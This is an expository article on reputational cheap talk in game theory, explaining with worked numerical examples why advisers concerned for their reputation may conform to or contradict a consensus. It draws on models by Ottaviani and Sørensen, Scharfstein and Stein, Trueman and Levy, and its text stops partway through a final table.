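# Conformist and contrarian experts: how concern for reputation makes advisers agree or disagree with the consensus

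## Advice given for the sake of reputation

Reputational cheap talk is the branch of game theory that studies experts who give advice in order to look well informed. Such an expert knows something the audience does not and makes a statement about it. The statement has no direct effect on the expert's payoff, but the expert later gains or loses depending on what the audience concludes about the quality of the expert's information. Economists have used this idea to study stock analysts, economic forecasters, business consultants, managers and politicians. They mainly ask whether people with this motive say what they know. If not, they also ask whether these people lean towards what everybody already believes or away from it.

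Suppose an investor asks an analyst whether a company's shares will rise or fall over the coming year. Everyone, including the analyst, initially puts the probability of a rise at 80%. The analyst then studies the company and finds evidence that points to a fall. The analyst owns no shares, earns no commission and does not care what the investor does with the money. But the analyst does care how good the investor will think the analyst is a year from now, after comparing the advice with the share price. Should the analyst pass on the bad news?

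Game theorists call the analyst the expert and the investor the evaluator. The state is the fact at issue, here whether the shares rise or fall. The prior, or consensus, is the 80% probability that everyone gives to a rise before the analyst speaks. The signal is the analyst's private evidence, and ability is how accurate an expert's signal is. Reputation is the evaluator's belief about that ability after receiving the message and, usually, observing the state. The usual reference is the work of the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen. In their paper *Professional Advice* (2002), the expert receives a signal and sends a message, then the evaluator observes the state and works out the expert's reputation.

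### Biased advisers and reputation-minded ones

Talk is cheap, in the technical sense, when a message has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and the listener cannot verify it at the time. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that such talk can still be informative, because people act on what they hear, and a speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake has a reason to be truthful. In their example, Sally applies to a firm that has one demanding job and one undemanding job to fill. If she would be happiest in the job that fits her ability, the firm can believe what she says about her ability. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, the firm learns nothing from what she says, since she would claim high ability in either case.

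Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the cases between those extremes. A better-informed sender talks to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both, and the two want somewhat different decisions. Suppose the sender privately knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, and the sender wants an action 0.05 higher. Rough reports can be credible, but exact ones can't, because if the receiver took them literally, the sender would add 0.05 every time. In the most detailed equilibrium, the sender reveals only whether the number lies below 2/15, between 2/15 and 7/15, or above 7/15, and the receiver picks the middle of the interval. A sender whose number is exactly 2/15 would like an action of about 0.18. The two nearest available actions, 0.07 and 0.30, are equally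 far from that, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. The closer the two parties' preferences, the more informative the reports can be. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

The analyst in the example has no such stake in the decision. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) distinguish the "partisan" advice that Crawford and Sobel studied from "professional" advice, which is their own subject. In the partisan case, the modeller assumes that the two sides prefer different decisions. In the professional case, the conflict arises because the evaluator wants an accurate estimate of the expert's ability, while the expert wants a high one.

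In this respect, the analyst is rather like Sally when she wants the demanding job regardless. A lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* gives a sender who always wants the same action from the receiver as a standard case in which talk conveys nothing. The analyst's case differs because the evaluator sees the state before giving the grade. Saying "rise" is therefore a bet that helps the analyst's reputation if the shares go up and hurts it if they go down. An analyst with good news about the company likes that bet more than one with bad news does, so the message can carry information.

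### Career concerns

The idea of a reputational motive comes from the theory of career concerns, which Holmström first wrote down in 1982 and which appears in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström 1999). Eugene Fama had argued that managers' worry about their standing in the labour market would keep them honest and hard-working without any special contract. Holmström tested this argument with a model in which nobody, including the manager, knows the manager's talent at the start. Output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers set each year's wage by what past output suggests about talent. The manager has a reason to work harder than the wage alone would justify, because employers take high output as a sign of talent.

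Employers can also work out how much effort a manager in that position will put in, and they subtract it before judging talent. The effort therefore does not mislead them, but the manager cannot stop, because employers would read a drop in output as a lack of talent. Holmström compares this to a rat race. He concludes more generally that career motives can help or hurt, depending on how closely the manager's returns from reputation align with the firm's returns from output. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the effort model without changing the results qualitatively.

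The second half of Holmström's paper is closer to advice. There, a talented manager is one who is better at picking projects, so a successful investment raises the employer's estimate of the manager's talent and a failed one lowers it. These effects cancel out on average, so a risk-averse manager would rather not invest, and can always say that nothing worthwhile came up. In a more extreme version, only the manager knows how promising the project is and has no way to prove it. The only equilibrium then has no investment, even if the manager is indifferent to risk.

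Managers in that model can avoid evaluation by doing nothing. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, ruled this out by assuming that the state becomes known whatever the manager does. Ottaviani and Sørensen kept the assumption, so an analyst who agrees with the consensus is still evaluated.

### Two states, two signals

The simplest model of this kind has two states (the shares rise or fall) and two signals (good news or bad news). The expert's signal is right with probability (1 + *t*)/2, where *t* is the expert's ability, so it is always right when *t* = 1 and right half the time when *t* = 0. Suppose that *t* is either 0.8 or 0 with equal probability, and that the expert does not know which. Able experts then get the right signal 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time, which gives an average of 70%.

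Now let every expert report the signal honestly, and let the evaluator check the reports against what happened. The evaluator revises the estimate of ability by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to see with a head count. Of 1,000 experts, 500 are able, and 450 of those make a correct report. So do 250 of the other 500. That makes 700 correct reports, 450 of them from able experts. Among the 300 wrong reports, only 50 come from able experts. Hence

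P(able | correct) = 450/700 ≈ 0.643

P(able | wrong) = 50/300 ≈ 0.167

An expert who starts with a reputation of 0.50 thus rises to 0.643 after a correct report and falls to 0.167 after a wrong one. The fall is more than twice as large as the rise, but correct reports are more common, so the average reputation is still 0.7 × 0.643 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.50. Whenever the evaluator understands how experts behave, the average must equal the starting belief, so no style of reporting, honest or strategic, can raise the reputation of experts as a group. A single expert can hope to gain only by doing something the evaluator does not expect.

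The analysis therefore looks for equilibria, in which the expert sends the best message given how the evaluator will interpret it, and the evaluator interprets it correctly given how the expert behaves. An equilibrium is informative if the messages reveal something about the expert's signal, and babbling if they reveal nothing. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, because if the evaluator ignores what experts say, they have no reason to base their messages on their signals, and if they don't, the evaluator is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin consider babbling an absurd prediction for speakers who share a language and have no reason to lie, but it is more plausible when there is no informative equilibrium.

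### Temptation, equilibrium and wording

When the analyst has bad news about a popular stock, "what the analyst does" could mean three different things, and much of the confusion in this area comes from mixing them up.

If the investor expects honesty, the analyst is tempted to conceal bad news. Suppose the prior probability of a rise is 80% and the analyst receives a bad signal that is right 70% of the time. The probability of a rise falls to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, so a rise is still more likely than a fall. The analyst's reputation will be 0.643 if the forecast proves right and 0.167 if it proves wrong. Honestly saying "fall" therefore gives an expected reputation of 0.37 × 0.643 + 0.63 × 0.167, or about 0.34, while saying "rise" gives about 0.47.

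In equilibrium, however, the investor can make the same calculation as the analyst. If analysts say "rise" whichever signal they have, the investor learns nothing from the word, and the analyst's reputation stays at 0.50 whatever the shares do. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that with a prior this lopsided, the only possible equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. Honest reporting can survive when the prior is closer to even (between 30% and 70% with these numbers). An analyst who said "fall" instead would gain nothing, because Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the evaluator treats an unexpected message like one of the expected ones. The investor still puts the probability of a rise at 80%, so the analyst's bad news is lost, but the investor does not become more optimistic.

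When experts give numbers, what they are tempted to say again differs from what they say in equilibrium. Suppose the consensus forecast for economic growth is 2%, a forecaster's private evidence points to 4%, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 3%, and an evaluator who expects honesty will infer from it that the private evidence pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of around 3%, and so would look better informed if the evaluator believed the private evidence had pointed to 3%. Announcing 2.5% would create that impression. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, describe this as wanting the audience to think that the prediction rests on private information alone. The trick stops working once the evaluator sees through it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, conclude that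 equilibrium forecasts are "imprecise but not shaded", meaning that they are coarser than what the forecaster knows but not systematically pulled towards the consensus. The temptation may still matter in practice, because real audiences don't always see through the trick.

An equilibrium determines what a published report reveals, but not its wording. Farrell and Rabin note that Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, so long as the firm knew the code. Similarly, if every client knows that a broker's "hold" means "sell", the milder word misleads no one. Comparing published forecasts with outcomes therefore requires an assumption about what the forecasts mean. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that experts state the best estimate that their message supports. That seems a natural convention, but it is an addition to the theory, so a test of published figures is partly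 a test of the convention.

### Agreeing with whom?

An honest adviser can agree with the consensus. An analyst who says "I have seen bad news, and I still think a rise is 63% likely" is being honest. Herding here means leaning towards the prior or earlier reports more than one's own evidence warrants, and anti-herding means leaning away from them more than it warrants. Honest forecasts also vary less than the outcomes they predict, because forecasters with imperfect information give some weight to the prior. Ottaviani and Sørensen complain that the popular press often mistakes this lower variability for herding.

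It also matters whether the expert is agreeing with a prior or with an earlier speaker. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide one after the other, and the second may copy the first and ignore private evidence. They attribute this to correlation, since able managers tend to see the same things and a disagreement therefore makes both look less able. In *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) reply that copying generally needs no such correlation. Suppose the prior probability of a rise is 60% and a first expert credibly reports good news. A second expert with equally strong bad news is back at 60%, since the two signals cancel, and so would still rather say "rise". The first expert has influenced the second only by shifting the prior. The second expert is indifferent only if the original prior is exactly 50%, which is the one case that Scharfstein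 and Stein's assumptions allow in the symmetric version of the model. Correlation then gives the second expert a reason to copy. People who only want to make the right choice, with no reputation at stake, may also copy their predecessors when those choices outweigh their own evidence, so a run of identical recommendations is weak evidence about anyone's motives.

### Three views

Economists have reached three different conclusions about how a concern for reputation affects advice. Some conclude that it makes experts conform, because an expert who contradicts a strong consensus will probably turn out wrong and look incompetent. Others conclude that it makes experts contradict the consensus, because those who know they are able run less risk in doing so, and other experts imitate them to seem able. Ottaviani and Sørensen argue that when experts do not know their own ability, a rational audience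 corrects for any slant it can foresee, so advice becomes vaguer but not biased toward or against the consensus.

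## The view that reputation makes experts conform

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that worldly wisdom teaches that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed ...". Economists have since worked out several reasons why this might be true. The simplest explanation requires only one expert and a strong enough consensus.

### How strong the consensus must be

In the two-signal model, an evaluator who expects honesty gives the analyst a reputation of 0.643 after a correct forecast and 0.167 after a wrong one, whether the forecast was "rise" or "fall". The analyst therefore does best to forecast whichever outcome now looks more likely, and will pass on bad news only if it makes a fall more likely than a rise.

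Write *q* for the prior probability of a rise and E*t* for average ability, which is 0.4 in the running example. A signal is right with probability (1 + E*t*)/2, so Bayes' rule gives

P(rise | bad news) = *q*(1 − E*t*) / [*q*(1 − E*t*) + (1 − *q*)(1 + E*t*)]

This is no more than one half when *q* is at most (1 + E*t*)/2. The same calculation for good news requires *q* to be at least (1 − E*t*)/2. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that honest reporting is an equilibrium when

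(1 − E*t*)/2 ≤ *q* ≤ (1 + E*t*)/2

This is the truth-telling range. Here it runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

At a prior of 60%, bad news lowers the probability of a rise to about 39%. Saying "fall" then gives the analyst an expected reputation of 0.61 × 0.643 + 0.39 × 0.167, or 0.457, while saying "rise" gives 0.353, so the analyst reports the bad news. At a prior of 70%, the two are equal. At 80%, as in the opening example, echoing the consensus gives the higher expected reputation even after bad news, so the advice carries no information. Bad news would lower the probability of a rise from 80% to 63%, so an investor who would buy at 80% but not at 63% needs the analyst's evidence but doesn't get it.

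The size of the penalty for error does not affect this result, because the analyst has to make a forecast and the penalty is the same for either one. The result does depend on experts' average ability. If average ability were 0.8, experts could report honestly against any consensus up to 90%. Experts who know almost nothing can do so only when the odds are nearly even.

Evidence against the consensus also makes it less likely that the expert who receives it is able. With a 60% prior, 42% of able experts receive bad news about the shares, compared with 50% of the others. An analyst who receives bad news therefore has only a 0.457 chance of being able, which is also the reputation the analyst can expect after reporting it honestly. The analyst still reports it because lying would lead to an even lower expected reputation.

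Some conformity is possible inside the range too. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe another equilibrium in which experts sometimes suppress evidence that contradicts the consensus. With a 60% prior, a third of the analysts who have bad news say "rise". The investor allows for this, and on hearing "rise" puts the probability of a rise at 69%, instead of the 78% that would be justified if every analyst were honest.

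### Copying a colleague

Scharfstein and Stein wanted to explain why managers follow one another's investment decisions and ignore substantial evidence of their own. They were thinking of corporate investment, the stock market and decisions within firms. In their model, two managers, Alice and Bob, each decide whether to make the same kind of investment. It makes money in the high state and loses money in the low state, and not investing earns nothing. Each manager is either able or not, and neither knows which. Each receives a private signal about the state. Alice decides first, Bob sees her decision before making his own, and the labour market then judges how able each of them is.

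*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) gives a timeline in which the state becomes public after both decisions, whatever the managers have decided, and the market then takes the state into account when judging them.

The key assumption is that two able managers receive the same signal, so they are right or wrong together. In any other pair, the two signals are independent given the state. If Alice and Bob receive different signals, the market can conclude that at least one of them is not able.

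Suppose able managers get the right signal 90% of the time and others 50% of the time, each manager has an even chance of being able, and the two states are equally likely. Alice declines to invest, which reveals that her signal was bad. Bob's signal is good. The two signals cancel, so Bob again considers the two states equally likely. If the market expects him to act on his own signal, his reputation will depend on the outcome as follows.

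| Bob's decision | If all signals are independent | If able managers see the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right, same as Alice's | 0.643 | 0.659 |
| Right, different from Alice's | 0.643 | 0.600 |
| Wrong, same as Alice's | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Wrong, different from Alice's | 0.167 | 0.067 |

With independent signals, Bob expects a reputation of about 0.405 whether he copies Alice or not. With correlated signals, he expects 0.333 from investing on his own and 0.496 from copying her. Most of the difference comes from cases where he is wrong, through an effect economists call "sharing the blame". The same evidence can mislead two able managers, so a manager who is wrong along with another keeps some credit, while one who is wrong alone keeps almost none.

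On these numbers Keynes overstated his case, since succeeding unconventionally (0.600) is still much better for Bob's reputation than failing conventionally (0.333). But Bob doesn't control whether he succeeds. He is equally likely to be right whether he agrees or disagrees, and agreeing gives him a better reputation both when he is right and when he is wrong.

The market can also work this out, so it learns nothing about Bob from a decision he would make with either signal. In the equilibrium that Scharfstein and Stein emphasize, Alice follows her evidence, Bob copies her, and his reputation stays at 0.50. Bob copies to avoid taking the blame alone, yet his reputation doesn't suffer if the copied decision fails. Moreno de Barreda points out that Bob could just as well do the opposite of Alice every time, because investing is only cheap talk for him. Scharfstein and Stein choose the version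 that is better for the firm.

### The dispute over correlation

Scharfstein and Stein wrote that if able managers' signals were independent, "our results concerning herd behavior fail to go through". Bob is indifferent in the middle column of the table, which seems to support their claim.

But as Ottaviani and Sørensen point out, Bob is indifferent only because the managers start at exactly even odds. With a prior of 50%, Alice's decision moves the probability of the high state to 30% or 70%, the two ends of the truth-telling range, where Bob is indifferent. With a prior of 60%, a decision by Alice to invest moves the probability to 78%, which is outside the range. Bob then faces a strong consensus, like the lone analyst. If he has bad news, he expects a reputation of 0.357 from declining and 0.452 from copying Alice, so he has a reason to copy her even though their signals are independent.

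Scharfstein and Stein arrived at even odds by assuming that able managers and others are equally likely to receive good news, so that managers can't learn anything about their ability from a signal alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen object that this can be true for only one value of the prior. If it is true for Alice, it can't also be true for Bob, because her decision changes the odds before he decides. Even with this assumption, the claim fails in richer models. When they add a third signal that means "no news", Bob may ignore his evidence even though the prior is even and the signals are independent. Correlation changes how the market interprets Bob's success or failure, but it only strengthens an existing tendency to copy.

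At a prior of 60%, whether copying harms the firm depends on the payoffs. If a good investment gains as much as a bad one loses, an owner who knew both signals would also invest. But if a good investment earns 1 and a bad one loses 2, the project has an expected profit of 0.33 on the public evidence after Alice invests. Bob's bad signal cancels her good one, leaving an expected loss of 0.2, but he still invests.

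Ottaviani and Sørensen find that in a longer line of managers, each with an independent signal, copying eventually begins with probability one, whatever the prior. Once it begins, later decisions add no information, so adding more managers does not improve the public evidence. With the accuracy figures used here and a 60% prior, a long line ends up repeating the wrong decision about 22% of the time.

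Herding does require correlation in some narrower cases. If Alice and Bob are considering unrelated projects, he learns nothing about his project from her decision, and only correlation could give him a reason to copy it. Copying also requires correlation when some signals are conclusive, because no consensus can outweigh them, and when managers know a moderate amount about their own ability. But in the ordinary case Ottaviani and Sørensen have the better argument, and their result strengthens the conformity view. Studies have found that security analysts tend to make similar errors, and an economist can explain this by concern for reputation without assuming that able analysts all saw the same misleading evidence.

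### Shading a forecast

An expert who reports a number can conform partially. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that experts' signals are distributed symmetrically around the truth, that abler experts' signals are more likely to be close to it, and that the prior is symmetric and highest at its mean. According to their Proposition 5, an expert whom the evaluator believes to be honest always gains by moving the report slightly towards the prior mean, because extreme reports are more likely to look like the result of poor information.

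For example, a forecaster with a prior mean of 2% for economic growth and an equally precise signal of 4% is tempted to announce 2.5% instead of the honest 3%. This forecaster expects growth of 3%, and 2.5% is what an honest forecaster with a signal of 3% would announce.

For normally distributed beliefs, Ottaviani and Sørensen give the general formula. If *w* is the weight that an honest forecast puts on the private signal, then

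honest forecast = *w* × signal + (1 − *w*) × prior mean

tempting forecast = *w*² × signal + (1 − *w*²) × prior mean

If the private signal and the prior are equally precise, *w* is one half and the forecasts are 3% and 2.5%. If the signal is three times as precise as the prior, *w* is three quarters and the forecasts are 3.5% and about 3.1%. The two forecasts are the same when the signal is perfect or there is no prior information. The forecaster's attitude to risk makes no difference, but it matters that forecasters know no more about their own ability than the evaluator does.

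The forecaster is tempted to do this, but it is not an equilibrium. Suppose the evaluator learns to expect a forecast of 2.5% when the forecaster's signal is 4%. The forecaster still wants to suggest a signal of 3%, and now has to announce 2.25% to do so. If the evaluator adjusts again, the forecast falls to 2.125%, and so on towards 2%, where it would reveal nothing about the signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen therefore call the incentive to herd self-defeating. No equilibrium reveals the signal exactly, although a rougher report can still be credible, such as whether the signal was above or below 2%.

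Whether forecasters shade their forecasts depends on how sophisticated the audience is. An evaluator who measures only the distance between the forecast and the outcome will get the honest 3%, because that is the forecaster's best guess. An evaluator who infers the signal from the forecast, assuming the forecaster is honest, will get 2.5%. An evaluator who foresees the shading will get the rougher report. The conformity view is strongest in the second case, which seems plausible for clients who know something about forecasting but little about forecasters' motives. Ottaviani and Sørensen also expect caution to persist in equilibrium if forecasters care directly about accuracy as well as reputation.

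### When the truth may not come out

In all these models the evaluator eventually learns the truth. The pressure to conform is much greater when that is in doubt. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) applies the idea to news outlets. Readers who are unsure how good an outlet is will think better of it when its reports fit what they already believe, so an outlet that wants a reputation for quality has a reason to slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs. According to *Spin Cycle*, Chicago Booth's summary of the research, this bias does not require readers who want their views confirmed, reporters who want to promote their own, or political pressure on the owners. Gentzkow and Shapiro find that it can arise even when it makes everyone in the market worse off.

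The two-signal model illustrates how much checking matters. Suppose readers think a claim is 60% likely to be true, expect outlets to be honest, and never find out whether it is true. If an outlet confirms the claim, its reputation rises from 0.50 to 0.537, because able outlets are more likely to report what is probably true. If it denies the claim, its reputation falls to 0.457. These figures don't depend on the outlet's evidence, so every outlet prefers to confirm the claim and honest reporting can't be an equilibrium.

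If readers sometimes learn the truth, an outlet that confirms the claim against its own evidence risks exposure. With a 60% prior, honest reporting is possible if readers learn the truth at least 44% of the time. This fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's prediction that bias is less severe when consumers receive independent evidence. They also predict that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, and present empirical evidence consistent with both predictions.

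Sometimes the advice affects whether anyone finds out if the expert was right. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) study an expert who recommends either a safe course or a risky one, such as a conservative treatment or an innovative procedure. The client always follows safe advice, and is more likely to follow risky advice if the expert has a high reputation. Success or failure is visible only if the client tries the risky course. Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that safe advice leaves the expert's reputation unchanged, so the expert, like Holmström's manager, can protect their reputation by choosing the safe option.

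The expert recommends the risky course if its probability of success is at least

loss from failure / (gain from success + loss from failure)

where the gain and the loss are changes in the value of the expert's reputation. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that this threshold rises with reputation, so that the most respected experts are the most cautious, provided that failure becomes sufficiently more damaging, relative to the benefit of success, as reputation grows. They suggest that respected experts also have more to fear because clients try their risky ideas more often, which makes failures more visible. But it makes successes more visible in the same proportion, and so it cancels out of the formula. The result therefore depends entirely on the condition about failures, and they give examples in which the relationship can reverse when the condition does not hold.

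The gains and losses in the stock example meet the condition. An expert with a reputation of 0.50 gains 0.143 from a success and loses 0.333 from a failure, so they need a 70% chance of success before recommending a risky course. A senior expert with a reputation of 0.80 gains only 0.078 and loses 0.356, which raises the threshold to 82%. Senior experts who behave this way would recommend risky courses less often than juniors, but succeed more often when they did. Lukyanov and Vlasova suggest a bonus for success as a remedy. A bonus worth 0.1 on the same scale would lower the senior expert's threshold to 67%.

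*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, by contrast, presents a model in which decision makers with a high reputation are less likely to herd, because they have more confidence in their private signals and their reputation protects them after a bad outcome. In the stock example, this protection appears only when reputation is close to its maximum. At a reputation of 0.95, a failure lowers it by just 0.158, but a success raises it by only 0.022, so the threshold for recommending a risk still rises, to 88%.

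The argument about confidence is stronger when the market judges every expert, cautious or not. A reputation of 0.80 widens the truth-telling range from 0.3–0.7 to 0.18–0.82, so a respected analyst can contradict a consensus that an average one would not. A high reputation can make an expert bolder when the truth will come out anyway, but more cautious when safe advice keeps it hidden.

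## The view that reputation makes experts contradict

Most of the models of conformity assume that experts know no more about their own ability than their audience does, but many experts surely do. An analyst knows how much work went into a report and how often their earlier, unpublished hunches turned out right. Contradicting the consensus can then be a way for experts to signal their ability.

A strong consensus outweighs weak evidence but not strong evidence. In the stock example, the prior probability of a rise is 80%, and half of the analysts are able, with signals that are right 90% of the time. An able analyst receives bad news 26% of the time and then believes that a rise is only 31% likely. The other analysts have worthless signals, so they expect a rise whatever their signal. If all analysts simply named the outcome they thought more likely, only able ones would ever say "fall".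 Saying it would therefore prove ability, so the others would want to say it too.

### The two-signal model with known ability

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, describe the most informative equilibrium when experts know their own ability and the evaluator does not. The able expert always reports the signal honestly. When the prior is lopsided, the weak expert reports every signal that agrees with it but only some of those that disagree. A weak expert will behave this way only if both messages lead to the same expected reputation, and this condition determines how often the expert contradicts the prior.

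Let *c* be the share of uninformed analysts (those with worthless signals) who say "fall". Since the two groups are the same size, Bayes' rule gives these reputations:

| Message and outcome | Reputation | Value when *c* = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| "Fall", and the shares fall | 0.9 / (0.9 + *c*) | 0.83 |
| "Fall", and the shares rise | 0.1 / (0.1 + *c*) | 0.35 |
| "Rise", and the shares rise | 0.9 / (1.9 − *c*) | 0.53 |
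| "Rise", and the shares fall | 0.1 / (1.1 − *c*) | 0.11 |

An uninformed analyst believes that the shares will rise with probability 0.8, and so is indifferent between the two messages when

0.8 × 0.1/(0.1 + *c*) + 0.2 × 0.9/(0.9 + *c*) = 0.8 × 0.9/(1.9 − *c*) + 0.2 × 0.1/(1.1 − *c*)

If *c* were zero, "fall" would bring a reputation of 1 whatever happened, so every uninformed analyst would switch to "fall". If *c* were 0.5, meaning that uninformed analysts reported every signal honestly, "fall" would bring an expected reputation of only 0.26, against 0.55 for "rise", so they would switch back to "rise". At *c* ≈ 0.19, both messages bring an expected reputation of about 0.44. Uninformed analysts receive a bad signal half the time, so at this value of *c* they report about 38% of their bad signals and suppress the rest.

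An uninformed analyst therefore contradicts the consensus about 19% of the time, despite believing the consensus is 80% likely to be right. In this model, unlike in Scharfstein and Stein's, being wrong alone damages an analyst's reputation less than being wrong with the crowd. An analyst who wrongly says "fall" is left with a reputation of 0.35, compared with only 0.11 for one who wrongly says "rise", because able analysts seldom say "rise" wrongly.

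Able analysts gain from being honest. An able analyst with bad news expects a reputation of 0.68 from saying "fall" and 0.24 from saying "rise". With good news, the analyst expects 0.51 from saying "rise" and 0.36 from saying "fall".

The investor also learns something. At a prior of 80%, analysts who did not know their own ability could only babble. Now that they know it, "rise" raises the probability of a rise to 88% and "fall" lowers it to 51%. An investor who would buy at 80% but not at 63% now decides not to buy after hearing "fall". If every analyst honestly reported every signal, "fall" would lower the probability only to 63%. It has a stronger effect here because uninformed analysts suppress most of their worthless bad signals, so 58% of those who say "fall" are able. But bluffing still makes "fall" less informative than it would be if uninformed analysts never contradicted the consensus,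 in which case it would lower the probability to 31%.

When the consensus is stronger, even able experts say things they do not believe. At a prior of 95%, an able analyst with bad news still thinks a rise is 68% likely, yet says "fall", because agreeing would make the analyst look like the many who have nothing to add. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that anyone who contradicts such a strong consensus is predicting the less likely outcome. The investor therefore takes "fall" to mean something like "I have seen a bad sign", and lowers the probability of a rise from 95% to about 80%.

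Bluffing of this kind also occurs outside the two-signal model. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) studies advisers competing for a listener, and it includes a single-speaker version in which a "quack" may contradict what the listener already believes. Such a speaker need not like disagreeing, and would agree with the listener if agreement earned as much credit.

### Analysts and managers who know their ability

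Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, introduced experts who know their own ability. His analysts forecast company earnings, and clients judge the analysts once the earnings are known. Ottaviani and Sørensen say that the equilibrium just described resembles his. But Trueman drew the opposite conclusion from it, that analysts release forecasts closer to prior expectations than their information justifies and also imitate forecasts that others have already announced.

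Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the advice with. The uninformed analysts in the example suppress 62% of their bad signals, so their reports agree with the consensus too often when compared with their signals. But these analysts never think a fall is the more likely outcome, so their reports contradict the consensus too often when compared with their beliefs. If the signals are worthless, it makes more sense to compare the reports with beliefs. If a weak analyst's signals contain some information, hiding them also hides that information, and Trueman's worry is justified. Known ability therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that the published record will look contrarian.

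In Avery and Chevalier's *Herding over the career* (1999), whether managers follow or contradict others depends on what they know about their own ability. As in Scharfstein and Stein's model, the market judges managers by the results of their decisions. Managers with no private information about their ability herd, while those with enough of it "anti-herd" inefficiently, going against others even when this makes a good decision less likely.

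How much is enough? In the stock example, suppose that each analyst has a private hint about their own ability, encouraging for half of them and discouraging for the rest. If the hint is right half the time, it is useless, and the only equilibrium at a prior of 80% is babbling. Now let it be right 62% of the time. An analyst with an encouraging hint and bad news about the shares has a 0.459 chance of being able:

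0.62 × 0.26 / (0.62 × 0.26 + 0.38 × 0.5) ≈ 0.459

This is also the reputation the analyst can expect from saying "fall", if only analysts in that position say it. Saying "rise" would bring an expected reputation of 0.458. So a hint that is right about 62% of the time is just accurate enough to make contradiction worthwhile, even though this analyst still thinks a rise is 57% likely. Experts need only a rough private idea of how good they are.

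The hint has to be private. If the investor could see it too, it would become part of the analyst's starting reputation, and an analyst known to be uninformed can't gain anything by pretending to be informed.

### Decision makers who reject advice

Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, studies decision makers who can draw on others' recommendations. These decision makers know how able they are and care about how able they seem once the result is known. She finds that they excessively contradict public information, whether it comes from the prior or from an adviser.

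The earlier calculation can also show how much this worsens decisions. Suppose a boss initially considers two courses equally promising, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time recommends one. The market hears the recommendation, sees the decision and later learns which course was better. A boss who cares only about reputation is then in the same position as the analyst facing an 80% consensus. Uninformed bosses overrule the adviser about 19% of the time and choose correctly in 69% of cases, instead of the 80% they would achieve by following the adviser. Able bosses follow their own evidence and are right 90% of the time. Overall, bosses are right slightly less than 80% of the time, so the firm would do marginally better to let the adviser decide. If uninformed bosses followed the adviser and able ones followed their own evidence, bosses would be right 85% of the time.

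This loss arises because the expert has the power to decide. An investor who hears "fall" from an analyst can allow for the chance that the analyst is bluffing, and would still buy at 51% if the stakes were equal on both sides. But when a boss bluffs, the firm acts on the bluff without anyone correcting it first.

Levy also finds that some decision makers refuse free advice. Someone who only wanted to decide well would have little reason to refuse it, since they could always listen and then ignore it, but a careerist has to consider how consulting will look. Catonini and Stepanov (2019), in *Reputation and Information Aggregation*, interpret her result as decision makers neglecting advice to seem competent. A boss who acts alone and succeeds doesn't have to share the credit with an adviser, and acting alone suggests that the boss had good enough information to do without one.

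Levy's advisers bias their recommendations even when they care only about the outcome and have no reputation to protect, because they expect the decision maker to contradict them too often. The running example suggests one way this could happen. An uninformed boss overrules 19% of recommendations that are 80% likely to be right, but only 12% of those that are 95% likely to be right. An adviser who is 80% sure therefore has a reason to sound more certain. Once the boss expects this, he gives strong recommendations less weight, and the firm loses information that the adviser would have shared with a boss who had no career concerns.

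Effinger and Polborn built a model of anti-herding on rivalry between experts. In *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns*, an earlier version of her paper, Levy (2000) points out that her own results require neither a tournament, such as a contest for promotion, nor competition between decision makers and their advisers for wages or a future job.

### Exaggerated forecasts

When experts give numerical forecasts, the distance between a forecast and the consensus can indicate the forecaster's ability. Suppose the consensus forecast for growth is 2% and two forecasters both have evidence pointing to 4%. One has evidence three times as precise as the consensus and honestly forecasts 3.5%. The other has evidence only a third as precise as the consensus and honestly forecasts 2.5%. An evaluator who sees only the forecasts will tend to rate the first forecaster more highly.

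Ottaviani and Sørensen make this precise for normally distributed beliefs in their Proposition 6. They assume that forecasters know the precision of their own evidence, and that the evaluator expects each to announce an honest best estimate and later compares the forecast with the outcome. A forecast suggests greater ability the closer it is to the outcome and the farther it is from the consensus. The forecaster therefore always gains by exaggerating a little, announcing a forecast slightly farther from the consensus than the honest estimate.

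To see how strong the effect can be, let half of all forecasters have the more precise evidence and half the less precise, and let growth vary around 2% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the evaluator expects honest forecasts, the chance that a forecaster belongs to the better half is then:

| Forecast | Growth turns out 1% | Growth turns out 2% | Growth turns out 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
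| 2% | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 3% | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

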